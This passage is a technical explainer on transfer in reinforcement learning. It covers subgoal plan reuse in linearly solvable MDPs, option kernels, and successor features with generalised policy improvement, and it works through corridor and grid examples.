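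u⋆(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / Σ p(x″ | x) z(x″).

The agent therefore follows its default but favours desirable next states. Putting u⋆ back into the equation removes the minimum and leaves

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′).

This is linear in z and can be written as z = QPz, where Q is a diagonal matrix of the factors exp(−q). Repeated multiplication solves it. Linearity also lets an agent combine solutions. If the desirability at the exits is a weighted sum of two simpler cases, the desirability everywhere else is the same weighted sum. Infante, Jonsson and Gómez build on such compositions by partitioning the state space, defining subtasks for moving between the parts, and using the subtasks to estimate the optimal values, which the agent uses to choose its actions.

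To get shortest paths, Ringstrom and colleagues give the goal zero cost, obstacles infinite cost and every other state the same large cost c. In the seven-cell corridor, with the goal in cell 0 and a coin flip between left and right as the default, each step has a cost of about c + log 2, where log 2 is the added cost of replacing the coin flip with a deterministic move. From cell 2, v/c is about 2.28 for c = 5 and 2.03 for c = 50, and it approaches the path length of 2 as c grows.

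In Todorov's version, the agent directly chooses the distribution over next states. Ringstrom and colleagues replace states with state-action pairs and let the agent control only its choice of action. The equation stays linear if moves are deterministic. If moves are noisy, a geometric mean over the possible next states replaces the ordinary average, and the agent has to solve a nonlinear equation by iteration. Their theory of plan reuse assumes deterministic moves throughout.

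### From policies to jumps

The agent solves this equation once for every possible subgoal location. On an open 20-by-20 grid, that means 400 policies, each leading to a different cell from anywhere else on the grid.

A planner that only has to choose the order of visits doesn't need the individual steps. For one policy with goal g, let U hold the transition probabilities among non-goal state-action pairs and H the probabilities of moving straight into the goal. The agent can arrive on its first move, its second, and so on, so the probability that it ever arrives is

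J = H + UH + U²H + … = (I − U)⁻¹H.

Ringstrom and colleagues call J the jump operator. The series is the same one that defines the successor representation, except that it has no discount and the process stops at the goal. In a deterministic environment, every entry for the goal is 1 if the agent reaches it and 0 if it doesn't. J leaves out the route, though v still gives its length.

*Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (Silver and Ciosek, 2012) describes planning with options, which are policies that come with a rule for stopping. An option model lets a planner jump from a starting state to the states where the option stops. For each starting state, it holds the expected reward R along the way and the discounted probability P of stopping in each state. Two models can be chained by multiplying their matrices, which gives P₁P₂ for the end states and R₁ + P₁R₂ for the reward.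 The algorithm builds models for several subgoals at once and uses each model to build the others as soon as it exists. It provably converges to the optimal models, even when moves are noisy. On path planning and the Tower of Hanoi, it needs a polynomial number of iterations, whereas planning with single moves takes exponential time.

However, the discounted probability in an option model combines the chance of arriving with the time it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 can mean a certain arrival after two steps or a 90% chance of arrival after one. Ringstrom and colleagues separate the two, with the chance in J and the travel cost in v, and their invariance conditions treat J and v differently.

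The feasibility function takes a starting point and a stored policy, and returns where the jump ends and which goal the agent completes there. Restricting it to subgoal locations gives the feasibility matrix K, where K(i, g) is 1 if the agent can get from subgoal i to subgoal g and 0 otherwise.

### Planning between subgoals only

A task in this framework is a set of subgoals, all of which the agent must complete. It can also include ordering rules, such as getting the axe before chopping the wood. The plan specifies which stored policy to call next for each combination of location and completed subgoals (recorded as one bit per subgoal).

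A call has three costs. It is infinitely expensive if it breaks an ordering rule, it carries a constant charge while the task is unfinished, and it costs as much as the journey, which is the v of the stored policy. Each cost becomes a diagonal matrix of exponentials, and the plan again comes from a linear equation:

z = Q_order Q_task Q_travel P_κ z.

P_κ combines the feasibility function with a uniform default choice among the policies. With nine subgoals there are 2⁹ = 512 records, nine locations and nine policies to call, so z has 512 × 9 × 9 = 41,472 entries. This number doesn't depend on the size of the grid, because every jump ends at a subgoal. An agent that doesn't start at a subgoal needs one more matrix-vector multiplication to compute how desirable each first subgoal is from its starting state.

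Ringstrom and colleagues prove that planning this way is optimal in a deterministic environment. The record doesn't change between one subgoal's completion and the next, so an optimal agent takes a shortest path to the next subgoal, and the library already contains that path. The proof assumes that the cost of a step doesn't depend on the record. If a robot has to walk slowly once it carries coffee, or a key opens a door, one stored policy per location is no longer enough.

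### Two conditions for keeping the plan

When the subgoals move, the ordering rules and the charge for an unfinished task stay as they were. Only Q_travel and P_κ depend on the grounding, which leads to two guarantees:

- If K is unchanged and all travel costs between subgoals change by the same constant, the old plan completes the task at the lowest possible cost.
- If only K is unchanged, the old plan still completes the task, but it may take longer than necessary.

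For the second guarantee, Ringstrom and colleagues set the travel cost to zero under both groundings, which makes the two equations identical, so the resulting plan does not depend on distances. An agent can instead keep a plan computed with the old distances. That plan also satisfies the ordering rules, since breaking one has infinite cost, but it is still biased toward subgoals that used to be close.

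Three goals on a grid are enough to show each case. The agent starts at goal 1 and has to visit goals 2 and 3 in either order. In the first grounding, the goals lie in one row, in columns 0, 2 and 5. In the second, they are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (4, 5), which makes the distance between each pair 4 steps longer. In the third, goals 2 and 3 swap their original places. In the fourth, the goals have their original spacing, but goal 2 is at the bottom of a one-cell pit that the agent can enter but not leave.

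| Grounding | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 2 | Order 1-2-3 | Order 1-3-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All distances 4 longer | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| Goals 2 and 3 swapped | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Goal 2 in a pit | 2 | – | 7 | 3 | fails | 10 |

The original plan, 1-2-3, is still the best after the uniform change, by the same margin of three steps. After the swap, it takes 8 steps when 5 would be enough, because the agent walks past goal 3 to reach goal 2 and then has to turn back. Walking past a goal doesn't complete it, because the agent has to perform a special action. With goal 2 in the pit, K has changed, and the old plan strands the agent there before it can complete goal 3.

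A plan that ignores distances ranks the two orders equally. If it picks each half the time, it averages 6.5 steps after the swap, fewer than the old plan takes. But it also averages 6.5 steps under the original grounding, where the best order takes 5. In the pit example, it fails half the time.

Ringstrom and colleagues illustrate the conditions with four environments that each contain a cliff the agent can descend but not climb. The first two tasks have the same K, and their distances differ by a constant, so one plan is optimal for both. The third has the same K but different relative distances, so it can share only a plan that ignores travel cost with the first two. In the fourth, the cliff separates the subgoals differently. This changes K, so no plan carries over under either condition.

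### How strict the conditions are

It is hard to move several subgoals so that all the distances between them change by the same nonzero amount. Nine subgoals have 36 distances between them, or 72 if distance depends on the direction of travel. On a grid with only horizontal and vertical moves, the change must also be even when there are three or more subgoals, because every closed walk has an even number of steps. The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to keep the distances unchanged, for instance by moving the whole set of subgoals to a similar part of the building.

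The old plan can still be optimal when the condition doesn't hold. In the three-goal example, both orders include the leg between goals 2 and 3, so if that leg is equally long in either direction, 1-2-3 is best whenever goal 2 is at least as close to the start as goal 3. The old plan also stays optimal if a connection it doesn't use is lost, because the loss can only make the alternatives worse. Small departures from a uniform change don't matter either, provided the old plan was better than the alternatives by a large enough margin. For example, if every distance grows by either 4 or 5 steps, 1-2-3 takes at most 15 steps and 1-3-2 takes at least 16.

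The constant can also differ from one goal to another. Every plan arrives at each remaining goal exactly once, so a change that adds the same number of steps to every arrival at one goal lengthens all plans equally. If the new coffee machine takes ten steps longer to fill a cup, for example, the best order of visits stays the same. But if the machine is at the end of a long passage, the robot has to walk the passage again on the way out unless coffee is its last stop, so the move lengthens plans that end with coffee less than the others.

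### The eigenvector argument and the end of the task

Ringstrom and colleagues' argument for the first condition needs a correction. They note that z is an eigenvector of the matrix on the right-hand side of the planning equation. Adding α steps to every distance multiplies all the travel factors by λ = exp(−cα), and multiplying a matrix by a number doesn't change its eigenvectors, so the solution should stay the same.

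But desirability at the end of the task is always 1, however far apart the subgoals are. The longer distances scale only the part of the matrix that describes the unfinished task. Each remaining goal adds one journey, and each journey multiplies z by λ, so with k goals left z is multiplied by λ^k. Because this factor depends on k, the new z is not a scalar multiple of the old one.

The agent's choices still don't change, because it only compares calls that it could make with the same record. These calls all have the same k, so λ^k cancels in the formula for u⋆. In the three-goal example with a cost of 1 per step, the desirabilities of going first to goal 2 and first to goal 3 are e⁻⁵ and e⁻⁸, leaving out factors that both orders share. The agent therefore goes to goal 2 first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. When each distance grows by 4, both desirabilities are multiplied by λ² = e⁻⁸,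 giving e⁻¹³ and e⁻¹⁶, and the probability is still 0.953.

This cancellation requires every jump to complete a new goal. Suppose goals 1 and 2 are done and equally far from goal 3, but the agent may still call the policy that takes it from one completed goal to the other. If that wasted journey has a travel factor b and the default is to make each call half the time, solving the equation gives the wasted call a probability of b/2. When b is 0.5, this probability is 25%. It falls to 12.5% if longer distances halve all the travel factors, so the agent's choices now depend on the constant.

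A plan that minimises path length would never include the wasted call, and the difference vanishes as the cost per step grows. Still, the simplest remedy is to forbid calls to policies for completed goals. The condition on travel costs requires this restriction anyway, because the distance from a subgoal to itself is zero under every grounding and can't grow along with the others. Ringstrom and colleagues report that the calculation ends after at most one multiplication per subgoal, but this count is also exact only with the restriction.

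The guarantee does not cover tasks that the agent can finish in different numbers of jumps. In these tasks, adding the same distance to every jump favours plans with fewer jumps, just as a per-step penalty favours shorter episodes.

### What skipping the calculation saves

Ringstrom and colleagues timed the whole procedure on a laptop and compared it with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman optimality equation to every combination of cell and record. For nine subgoals on a 20-by-20 grid, that makes 400 × 512 = 204,800 states, and value iteration has to start afresh whenever the subgoals move. The remapping agent builds its library once and then re-solves only the planning equation, which took the two milliseconds mentioned earlier. In their plot of total time against the number of tasks, the agent's time starts higher than value iteration's but hardly rises as tasks are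 added. Enlarging the grid from 15 by 15 to 60 by 60 had little effect on the time taken by the planner that works only between subgoals, but a large effect on value iteration's.

They also ran the zero-shot version, which reuses the distance-blind plan without any calculation. Saving those two milliseconds per task makes no practical difference to a robot that needs half a minute to walk to the coffee machine, and the robot can lose a lot of time by taking a longer route. With nine subgoals, re-solving is nearly always the better choice.

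Skipping the calculation saves more time when there are more subgoals. Re-solving takes about 2^N × N⁴ operations for N subgoals, which is 3.4 million for nine. If the time grows in proportion, 15 subgoals would take about a second and 20 would take about 100 seconds. Checking whether the old plan is still valid only requires comparing the old and new tables of K and of the distances, which have 400 entries each for 20 subgoals. But the old plan is guaranteed to stay optimal only if the distances between subgoals all change by the same amount. With 20 subgoals there are 190 such distances, so the a guarantee is harder to satisfy in the larger problems where reuse would save the most time.

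Equal feasibility is far easier to achieve. In a building without one-way passages, the agent can reach any place from any other, so every entry of K is 1 for every grounding and K doesn't need checking. The agent could then follow the old plan immediately, accepting a longer route at first, and switch to a better one when the calculation finishes.

### The price of the library

A complete library, with a policy for every location, can be used for an enormous number of tasks. Ringstrom and colleagues count these tasks by multiplying the number of ways to place the subgoals by the number of possible sets of ordering rules. For nine subgoals on 400 cells, this gives about 10⁴², though many of the sets of rules contradict themselves. However, the library grows with the square of the number of cells, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells would need a million policies and a table of 10¹² distances.

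A designer who knows that the coffee machine can stand in only five places needs only five policies for it. If the machine is somewhere else, the agent has to compute one new shortest-path policy. This is much less work than solving the whole task again, but it isn't zero-shot transfer.

After the subgoals move, the robot may walk through rooms it has never entered, so someone who approved the old plan by watching the robot carry it out has to check the new routes too. The stored policies avoid only what had an infinite cost when the agent computed them. If a vase has appeared in a corridor since then, every policy that uses the corridor is out of date.

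Reusing a plan is harder when movement is noisy. Suppose the robot sometimes slips but always reaches its target eventually. The outcome of each jump is still certain, and the two conditions hold for expected travel costs, as long as the robot commits to each subgoal until it gets there. But committing is no longer always best. A gust of wind on the way to goal 2 might leave the robot right beside goal 3, and if it chooses only at subgoals, it can't switch to goal 3. If the robot might also fall into the pit on the way, a matrix of zeros and ones isn't enough to compare a short, risky leg with a long, safe one.

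### Keeping track of success, failure and time

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the construction to noisy environments by recording more about how each jump ends. They drop rewards and describe a task with two functions. The goal function f_g(x, a) gives the probability that the agent achieves the goal in state x with action a, and f_c(x, a) gives the probability that it violates no constraint there. The best achievable probability of success, κ, satisfies

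κ(x) = max over a of { f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ p(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) }.

The agent either succeeds now without a violation, or neither succeeds nor commits a violation now and succeeds later. If several actions give the same κ, it chooses the one with the shortest expected time to success.

Ringstrom and Schrater then compute the probability that the resulting policy ends in success, and the probability that it ends in failure, for each final state and number of steps. The policy stops when the agent reaches the goal, violates a constraint, or enters a state from which success is impossible. The probabilities of all these endings sum to 1, and the full table of them is the state-time option kernel.

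Option kernels for two policies run in sequence can be chained by summing over all the places and times at which the first policy could have ended. This gives the probability that the pair ends in a certain place at a certain time. Suppose the leg to goal 2 takes two steps with probability 0.6 and three steps with probability 0.3, and fails otherwise, and the leg from there to goal 3 always takes three steps and succeeds with probability 0.8. The pair succeeds with probability 0.72, after five steps with probability 0.48 and after six with probability 0.24. An agent with only enough battery for five steps therefore succeeds with probability 0.48. Successor representations can't be chained like this, because they count visits along the way and don't record how the policy ends.

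In a deterministic environment, the option kernel K reduces to the table of distances. Ringstrom and Schrater show that dividing the value of a shortest-path policy by the cost per step gives the arrival time, and an infinite value means immediate failure.

Travel time matters when something else changes while the agent travels. In Ringstrom and Schrater's running example, a honey badger has to get a key before bringing honey and flowers to a friend, and it has to drink often enough to stay alive. Its thirst depends only on how long it has been walking, so it can predict its water level from the duration of each leg without a joint model of all positions and water levels. But because thirst depends on time, the first guarantee of grounding invariance no longer holds. Suppose the agent in the three-goal example can last 10 steps without water. Its plan works under the original grounding because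 it takes only 5 steps. When every distance grows by 4, the same order is still the shortest, but it takes 13 steps and the agent dies on the way.

In the example, the badger moves in its intended direction 95% of the time, and the best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. A matrix showing only which legs are possible would have marked every leg of that plan as feasible.

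The framework also remaps policies, with features as an intermediate layer. A location's features, such as "lake", determine what the agent can do there, such as drink. When the features move, the agent connects its stored policies to the new ones and updates only the parts of the model that changed.

Wherever the subgoals move, the agent can reuse its list of dead ends, the states from which the task's rules make success impossible. It finds them by solving a simplified problem that ignores the map and assumes it can complete any subgoal at any time. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the probability of success in the real environment is never higher than in this simplified problem. For example, if the rules require D before E and F, and the agent has already done E, the plan will fail however the rooms are arranged. The agent can therefore prune these branches from its search under every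 grounding. But a task that is possible in the simplified problem may still be impossible in the real environment.

The agent still has to search for a good sequence of policies. Ringstrom and Schrater do this by growing a tree of possibilities, which can become exponentially large. In one example, the agent earns a dollar each time it drives passengers from two hotels to the airport, and it needs ten dollars to get into a bar. With three policies to choose from at each of 30 steps, the tree has 3³⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the agent stores the whole trip as a fourth policy, ten choices are enough and the tree has 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million. But such shortcuts aren't guaranteed to contain the solution to the next task.

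Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their agents can also be too cautious, because an agent that maximises the probability of success will avoid any extra risk of a violation, however slow the safer plan is. The search also returns a fixed sequence of policies, so an agent that arrives at goal 2 late and short of water will carry on to goal 3 as planned, even if it is next to a lake. Ringstrom and Schrater leave to future work how to compute plans that respond to the outcome of each leg.

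## Choosing among stored policies with successor features

An agent can choose again after every step, taking the action with the highest estimated value under any of its stored policies. This lets it respond to the state it reaches, which it couldn't do if it followed a fixed sequence of policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) showed how to choose actions this way when the reward changes but the environment doesn't. The agent needs a fast way to evaluate each stored policy under the new reward, and a rule for picking an action from the results.

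### Evaluating stored policies under new weights

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. For a fixed policy π, the successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of the feature values after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + …] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

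Successor features also satisfy a recursion:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with the features in place of the reward. Any method that can learn a Q-function can therefore learn ψ, one component per feature, before anyone has chosen the weights. With one feature per state, ψ becomes the successor representation (in the convention that counts visits starting from the next state rather than the current one).

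In the seven-cell corridor, the first feature is 1 when the agent arrives in cell 0 ("arrived left"), and the second is 1 when it arrives in cell 6 ("arrived right"). The agent has stored two policies, "always left" and "always right". If it steps right from cell 2 and then always steps left, it reaches cell 0 on its fourth move, so the successor features are (0.9³, 0) = (0.729, 0). The table lists all four combinations of first step and stored policy for cell 2, with their values under two new sets of weights.

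| First step from cell 2, then stored policy | Successor features | Value for weights (1, 1.5) | Value for weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then always left | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right, then always left | (0.729, 0) | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| Left, then always right | (0, 0.590) | 0.886 | −0.590 |
| Right, then always right | (0, 0.729) | 1.094 | −0.729 |

New weights change only the last two columns, and each new entry takes two multiplications and an addition.

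### Generalised policy improvement

The rule for picking an action is generalised policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent looks for the highest value in such a table and takes the first step that goes with it:

π_GPI(s) = the action a that maximises max over i of Q^πi(s, a).

With weights (1, 1.5), the highest value in cell 2 is 1.094, for stepping right, so the agent steps right. It does the same in cells 3, 4 and 5, so its return from cell 2 is 1.094. In cell 1 it would go left, because the left goal is worth 1 from there and the right goal only 0.984. Unlike either stored policy, the combined policy is optimal from every cell.

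With weights (−1, −1), both stored policies end in a penalty. In cell 2, the highest value is −0.590, for stepping left and then heading for the right end, so the agent steps left. In cell 1, stepping left again would give an immediate reward of −1, while turning round and walking to the right end has a value of −0.656. The agent therefore steps right, back into cell 2, and then left again. It moves between cells 1 and 2 forever and earns 0. This is optimal because no reward in the task is positive, and neither stored policy behaves this way.

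Barreto and colleagues proved that GPI is never worse than any stored policy, from any state. To see why, suppose the agent follows GPI for n steps and then commits to whichever stored policy has the highest value in the state it has reached. If n is 0, it earns exactly what the best stored policy earns. One more step of GPI before committing can't lower the expected return, because the options that GPI compares include the first action of that stored policy, followed by the same policy. Writing Q_max(s, a) for the highest of the stored Q-values, this means that

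r + γ E[max over b of Q_max(s′, b)] ≥ r + γ E[Q^πi(s′, πi(s′))] = Q^πi(s, a)

for every stored policy πi. As n grows, discounting makes the eventual commitment irrelevant, and what remains is the return of GPI itself. In the penalty example, the returns from cell 2 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.729, −0.590, −0.590, −0.478 and −0.478, and they rise towards 0.

If every estimated Q-value is within ε of the truth, the GPI policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. Taking the maximum favours policies whose values the agent overestimates, so the errors don't average out. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept updating the successor features of whichever policy had the highest estimated value.

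### How far from optimal GPI can be

Being at least as good as the stored policies isn't much of a guarantee if they are all bad. A second theorem by Barreto and colleagues bounds the distance from the optimum. If stored policy j is optimal for weights w_j, then for new weights w

Q⋆(s, a) − Q^GPI(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · ( φ_max · min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε ).

The distance ‖w − w_j‖ measures how much the new task differs from solved task j, and the minimum picks out the nearest solved task. Multiplying this distance by φ_max, the length of the longest feature vector, bounds the difference in reward on a single step. As before, ε is the error in the estimated values. The factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from the earlier bound on the loss from keeping an old policy. That bound applies to the stored policy for the nearest task, and GPI is at least as good as that policy, apart from the error term.

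In the corridor, suppose the agent learned its two policies for weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new weights (1, 1.5) are 1.118 away from (0, 1), so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 22.4, although GPI's actual loss is zero. A better choice of w_j makes the bound far tighter, because the theorem holds for any weights for which the stored policy is optimal, not just those the agent trained on. "Always right" is optimal whenever the left reward is at most 0.656 times the right one. The nearest such weights are only 0.013 away from (1, 1.5), which gives a bound of 0.27.

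### New weights and new features

All of this applies when the reward weights change. But moving a goal can change the features instead, as it did when the feature was "collects coffee" and the coffee machine moved.

Suppose the second feature is "collected the prize" instead of "arrived right", and the prize moves from cell 6 to cell 1. The agent collects it on every arrival, and entering cell 1 doesn't end the episode. The weights (0, 1) still predict every reward perfectly, but the stored successor features describe collecting a prize in cell 6. In cell 2, next to the prize, the agent computes 0.729 for stepping right and 0.590 for stepping left. It walks to cell 6, where the episode ends, and earns nothing.

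With one feature per cell, moving the reward to cell 1 changes only the weights, so the stored successor features stay valid. From cell 2, stepping left and continuing left reaches cell 1 on the first move, for a value of 1, while stepping right and then always left reaches it on the third, for 0.81, so the agent steps left. In cell 1, its best option is to step right and then head left again, for 0.9. It goes back and forth and collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26, which is optimal. The agent uses the same two stored policies as before, neither of which stops at cell 1, but it has a more detailed record of where they go.

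That record takes a lot of memory. In an office with 1,000 cells and four actions, each stored policy needs 4,000 vectors of 1,000 numbers, or four million numbers, and this grows with the square of the number of cells. If the agent sees camera images, there may be no list of states. Barreto and colleagues note that the features need to cover only the transitions where a reward can occur, so a designer who knows that the coffee machine can stand in five places needs five features for it. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an intermediate option that stores a separate entry for each possible feature value, so the new reward can be any function of the features and not just a weighted sum. The number of entries grows quickly, since even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations.

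A complete set of features does not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose the reward moves to the far end of a long side corridor that no stored policy enters or moves along. The agent can evaluate each policy exactly, but they all have zero value. GPI evaluates only a single action followed by a stored policy, so it can detect the reward only from a neighbouring cell.

The stored successor features are also wrong if the new machine blocks a passage. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also describing the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features. Its version of the bound has two additional terms. One is small if at least one stored task had similar dynamics, but the other is small only if all of them did, because the value that determines the GPI action can come from any stored policy.

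This was tested on a three-by-four grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways and receives a penalty for each step. After training on four combinations of slipperiness and penalty, the agent was given the true weights for many unseen combinations. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features (one network that takes the task as an input) trained on the same four environments. A version trained with only one step penalty had the least accurate Q-value estimates but still chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, because errors in the size of the values often leave their order unchanged.

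### When the features can't express the reward

If nobody tells the agent the new weights, it has to estimate them from a sample of rewards. The usual method is least squares, which finds the weights that minimise the average of (r − φ · w)² over the sample. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the solution as

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[rφ].

The agent can compute the first factor before it knows the task, so afterward it only needs to compute the correlation between the reward and each feature. This calculation projects the reward onto the span of the features, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The result is exact if the reward lies in the span. Otherwise, the agent acts on the nearest reward in the span.

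The closest reward that the features can express can be useless for choosing actions. Suppose the two features are "arrived left" and "arrived right", and the new reward is 1 for arriving in cell 1. Both features are zero whenever the agent receives this reward, so the regression returns weights of (0, 0). Every action then has an estimated value of zero, and the agent moves arbitrarily, although it could earn a return of 5.26 starting from cell 2.

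In this case, the poor fit reveals the problem. But with "collected the prize" as a feature, the regression fitted perfectly and the agent still failed, so a low regression error doesn't show that the stored successor features are valid. To check whether they are, the designer can recompute the features on old transitions and see if they have changed.

A coarse feature can represent the new reward only partly, and the fitted weight depends on the sample. Suppose a feature equals 1 on arrival in cell 5 or cell 6, and the new reward is 1 for cell 5 and 0 for cell 6. The fitted weight is the average reward over the sampled arrivals in those two cells. It is 0.5 if they appear equally often and 0.9 if nine out of ten arrivals are in cell 5. Either way, the agent predicts the same reward for both cells.

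If the fitted reward is never off by more than δ on any step, the misfit adds at most 2δ/(1 − γ) to the loss, by the same argument as before. But least squares minimises the average error over the sample, so δ can be large in states that the sample rarely contains. (The misfit is one of three sources of error that Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish.)

Using one feature per cell avoids the misfit but requires far more data. With the two-feature description, the agent can find both weights from two noise-free rewards, one from each end of the corridor. With a feature for every cell, the reward in one cell doesn't help the agent predict the reward in any other, so it has to be told where the coffee machine is or visit cells until it finds it.

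The rewards of earlier tasks can also serve as the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, a 2019 follow-up to the original work, uses them this way and extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features. These features are easy to obtain, but the agent then describes a new task as a mixture of old ones, so it cannot represent a reward at a location that none of the old tasks rewarded.

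### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, the agent moved through four connected rooms containing twelve objects in three classes, picked up objects by passing over them, and finished at a goal. Every 20,000 steps, each class got a new reward between −1 and 1, so objects worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent went through 250 tasks, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 runs.

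The average return was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also draws on a library of old policies. That method's return was about twice that of Q-learning, which started afresh on each task. An agent that learned its features from the first 20 tasks did about as well as one with features that represented the rewards exactly. Irrelevant features and noise lowered performance gradually.

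To find out how much GPI contributed, the researchers also ran the agent without it, carrying over only the latest successor features. This version started ahead of policy reuse but ended at the same level. The agent with GPI stayed ahead of both throughout.

These results show faster learning rather than zero-shot transfer, because the agent kept learning throughout the 20,000 steps of each task. The objects also stayed in place, and only their rewards changed.

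The second experiment came closer to zero-shot transfer. A simulated two-joint arm had to move its tip to one of twelve targets, but the agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. During training, its performance also improved on the other eight, for which it had learned no specific policies. However, the features were the negated distances to all twelve targets, so the untrained targets only required new weights on features the agent was already predicting. A thirteenth target would have been a harder test, because the distance to it generally isn't a weighted sum of the distances to the other twelve.

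For each decision, the agent ran four neural networks, one per stored policy, to get the successor features of all nine actions. Computing Q-values from these features and the twelve weights took only another 4 × 9 × 12 = 432 multiplications. In the four rooms, the library grew by one policy per task because the researchers chose not to limit its size.

### Which policies to store

The bound suggests limiting the library by storing a new policy only if its weights are further than some threshold from all the stored ones. If the library is full, the new policy replaces the one with the nearest weights. Barreto and colleagues note that covering the space of weights with balls of a suitable radius would guarantee good performance on every task, but this can take many policies. With γ = 0.9 and feature vectors no longer than 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires every new task's weights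 to be within 0.05 of a solved task's. For three weights between −1 and 1, that takes more than 15,000 policies.

Most of these would be duplicates, since each policy is optimal for a whole cone of weights. A convex coverage set is a set of policies whose cones together cover all the weights under consideration, so it contains an optimal policy for every task. From cell 2 of the corridor, three behaviours are enough for any pair of weights: going left, going right and never finishing. However, *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a set often grows exponentially with the number of features.

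A smaller library can be enough if the agent combines its policies well. In the corridor, GPI needs only "always left" and "always right" to act optimally for every pair of weights, because it produces the third behaviour without a stored policy for it. In other problems, a smaller library may not be enough.

Alegre and colleagues obtain a guarantee with the option keyboard, an extension of GPI. Ordinary GPI uses the task's weights in every state. The option keyboard adds a learned meta-policy that chooses the weights based on the current state and the task. For example, a car that has to drive fast and keep to the right can put the weight on speed while the right lane is occupied, then shift it to keeping right.

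Alegre and colleagues' algorithm starts with one stored policy and trains the meta-policy on it. It then checks the tasks at the corners of the regions where different policies are best, because the largest loss is always at one of these corners. If an action would improve on the meta-policy but no choice of weights can produce it, the algorithm learns a new policy for that task and adds it to the library. It stops when it finds no such action. They proved that the resulting library is never larger than the smallest convex coverage set and that, with this library, the option keyboard is optimal for every weighted sum of the features. They assume non-negative weights, so a task that penalizes a feature needs a negated copy of that feature.

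In a mining task with three features, two or three stored policies were enough for nearly optimal returns. In another test, a robot arm had to place a block relative to two, four, six or eight target locations. The option keyboard's advantage over a method that builds a coverage set for ordinary GPI grew with the number of locations, even though both methods had the same amount of experience and the option keyboard used half of its experience on the meta-policy.

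The same library also helped the agent collect all items of one type before any of the other, a task that no weighted sum could express. This wasn't zero-shot transfer, because the agent had to train a new meta-policy. But a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a Q-function with a neural network, failed at the task altogether.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization*, do not use a library of policies. From a fixed dataset, they learn the range of successor features that the recorded behaviour could lead to, and one policy that can produce a chosen outcome. Given new reward weights, the agent looks for the best outcome in that range, but it can only select among outcomes that the data supports.

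### Which features to learn

Learning the features φ together with their successor features ψ can produce features that don't distinguish one state from another. The obvious training method is to minimise the error in the recursion, ‖φ + γψ − ψ‖², but *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) shows that this error is zero if φ and ψ are constants with φ = (1 − γ)ψ. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a network could reach zero error by outputting φ = 1 and ψ = 10 for every image, since 1 + 9 − 10 = 0.

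Training on rewards can stop the features from collapsing to a constant. One loss adjusts the weights w so that φ · w predicts the reward, and another adjusts φ and ψ so that ψ · w is a correct Q-function. Constant features no longer minimise the error, because the rewards aren't constant. The first loss must not alter the features, or it can drive them towards zero when rewards are rare. In mazes and simulated robots observed through images, over five runs each, the method learned as well as or better than earlier ways of preventing collapse. However, the agents kept training after each change of task, so these experiments didn't test zero-shot transfer. Features learned from past rewards also may not distinguish a place that has never had one.

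Ollivier instead asks which features are best when future rewards are unknown, meaning those that give the highest expected return over random tasks. The analysis assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The same features are best whether the tasks are single random goals, a few scattered rewards, or random rewards everywhere. They are the reward functions with the largest advantages under the reference policy relative to their own size, which means the rewards for which the choice of action matters most. These features vary slowly across the environment when γ is near 1 and capture short-range detail when γ is near 0. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning them, and it isn't clear how well the result holds for policies far from the reference.

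In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a method for learning a related set of features. They split an action's advantage into the immediate reward, which the agent can compute exactly once it knows the task, and the delayed effects, which it has to compress. For a given number of features, their choice of features approximates the delayed effects as well as possible, both on average over random rewards and in the worst case. Compressing the two parts together leaves some error until the number of features reaches the number of states times one less than the number of actions.

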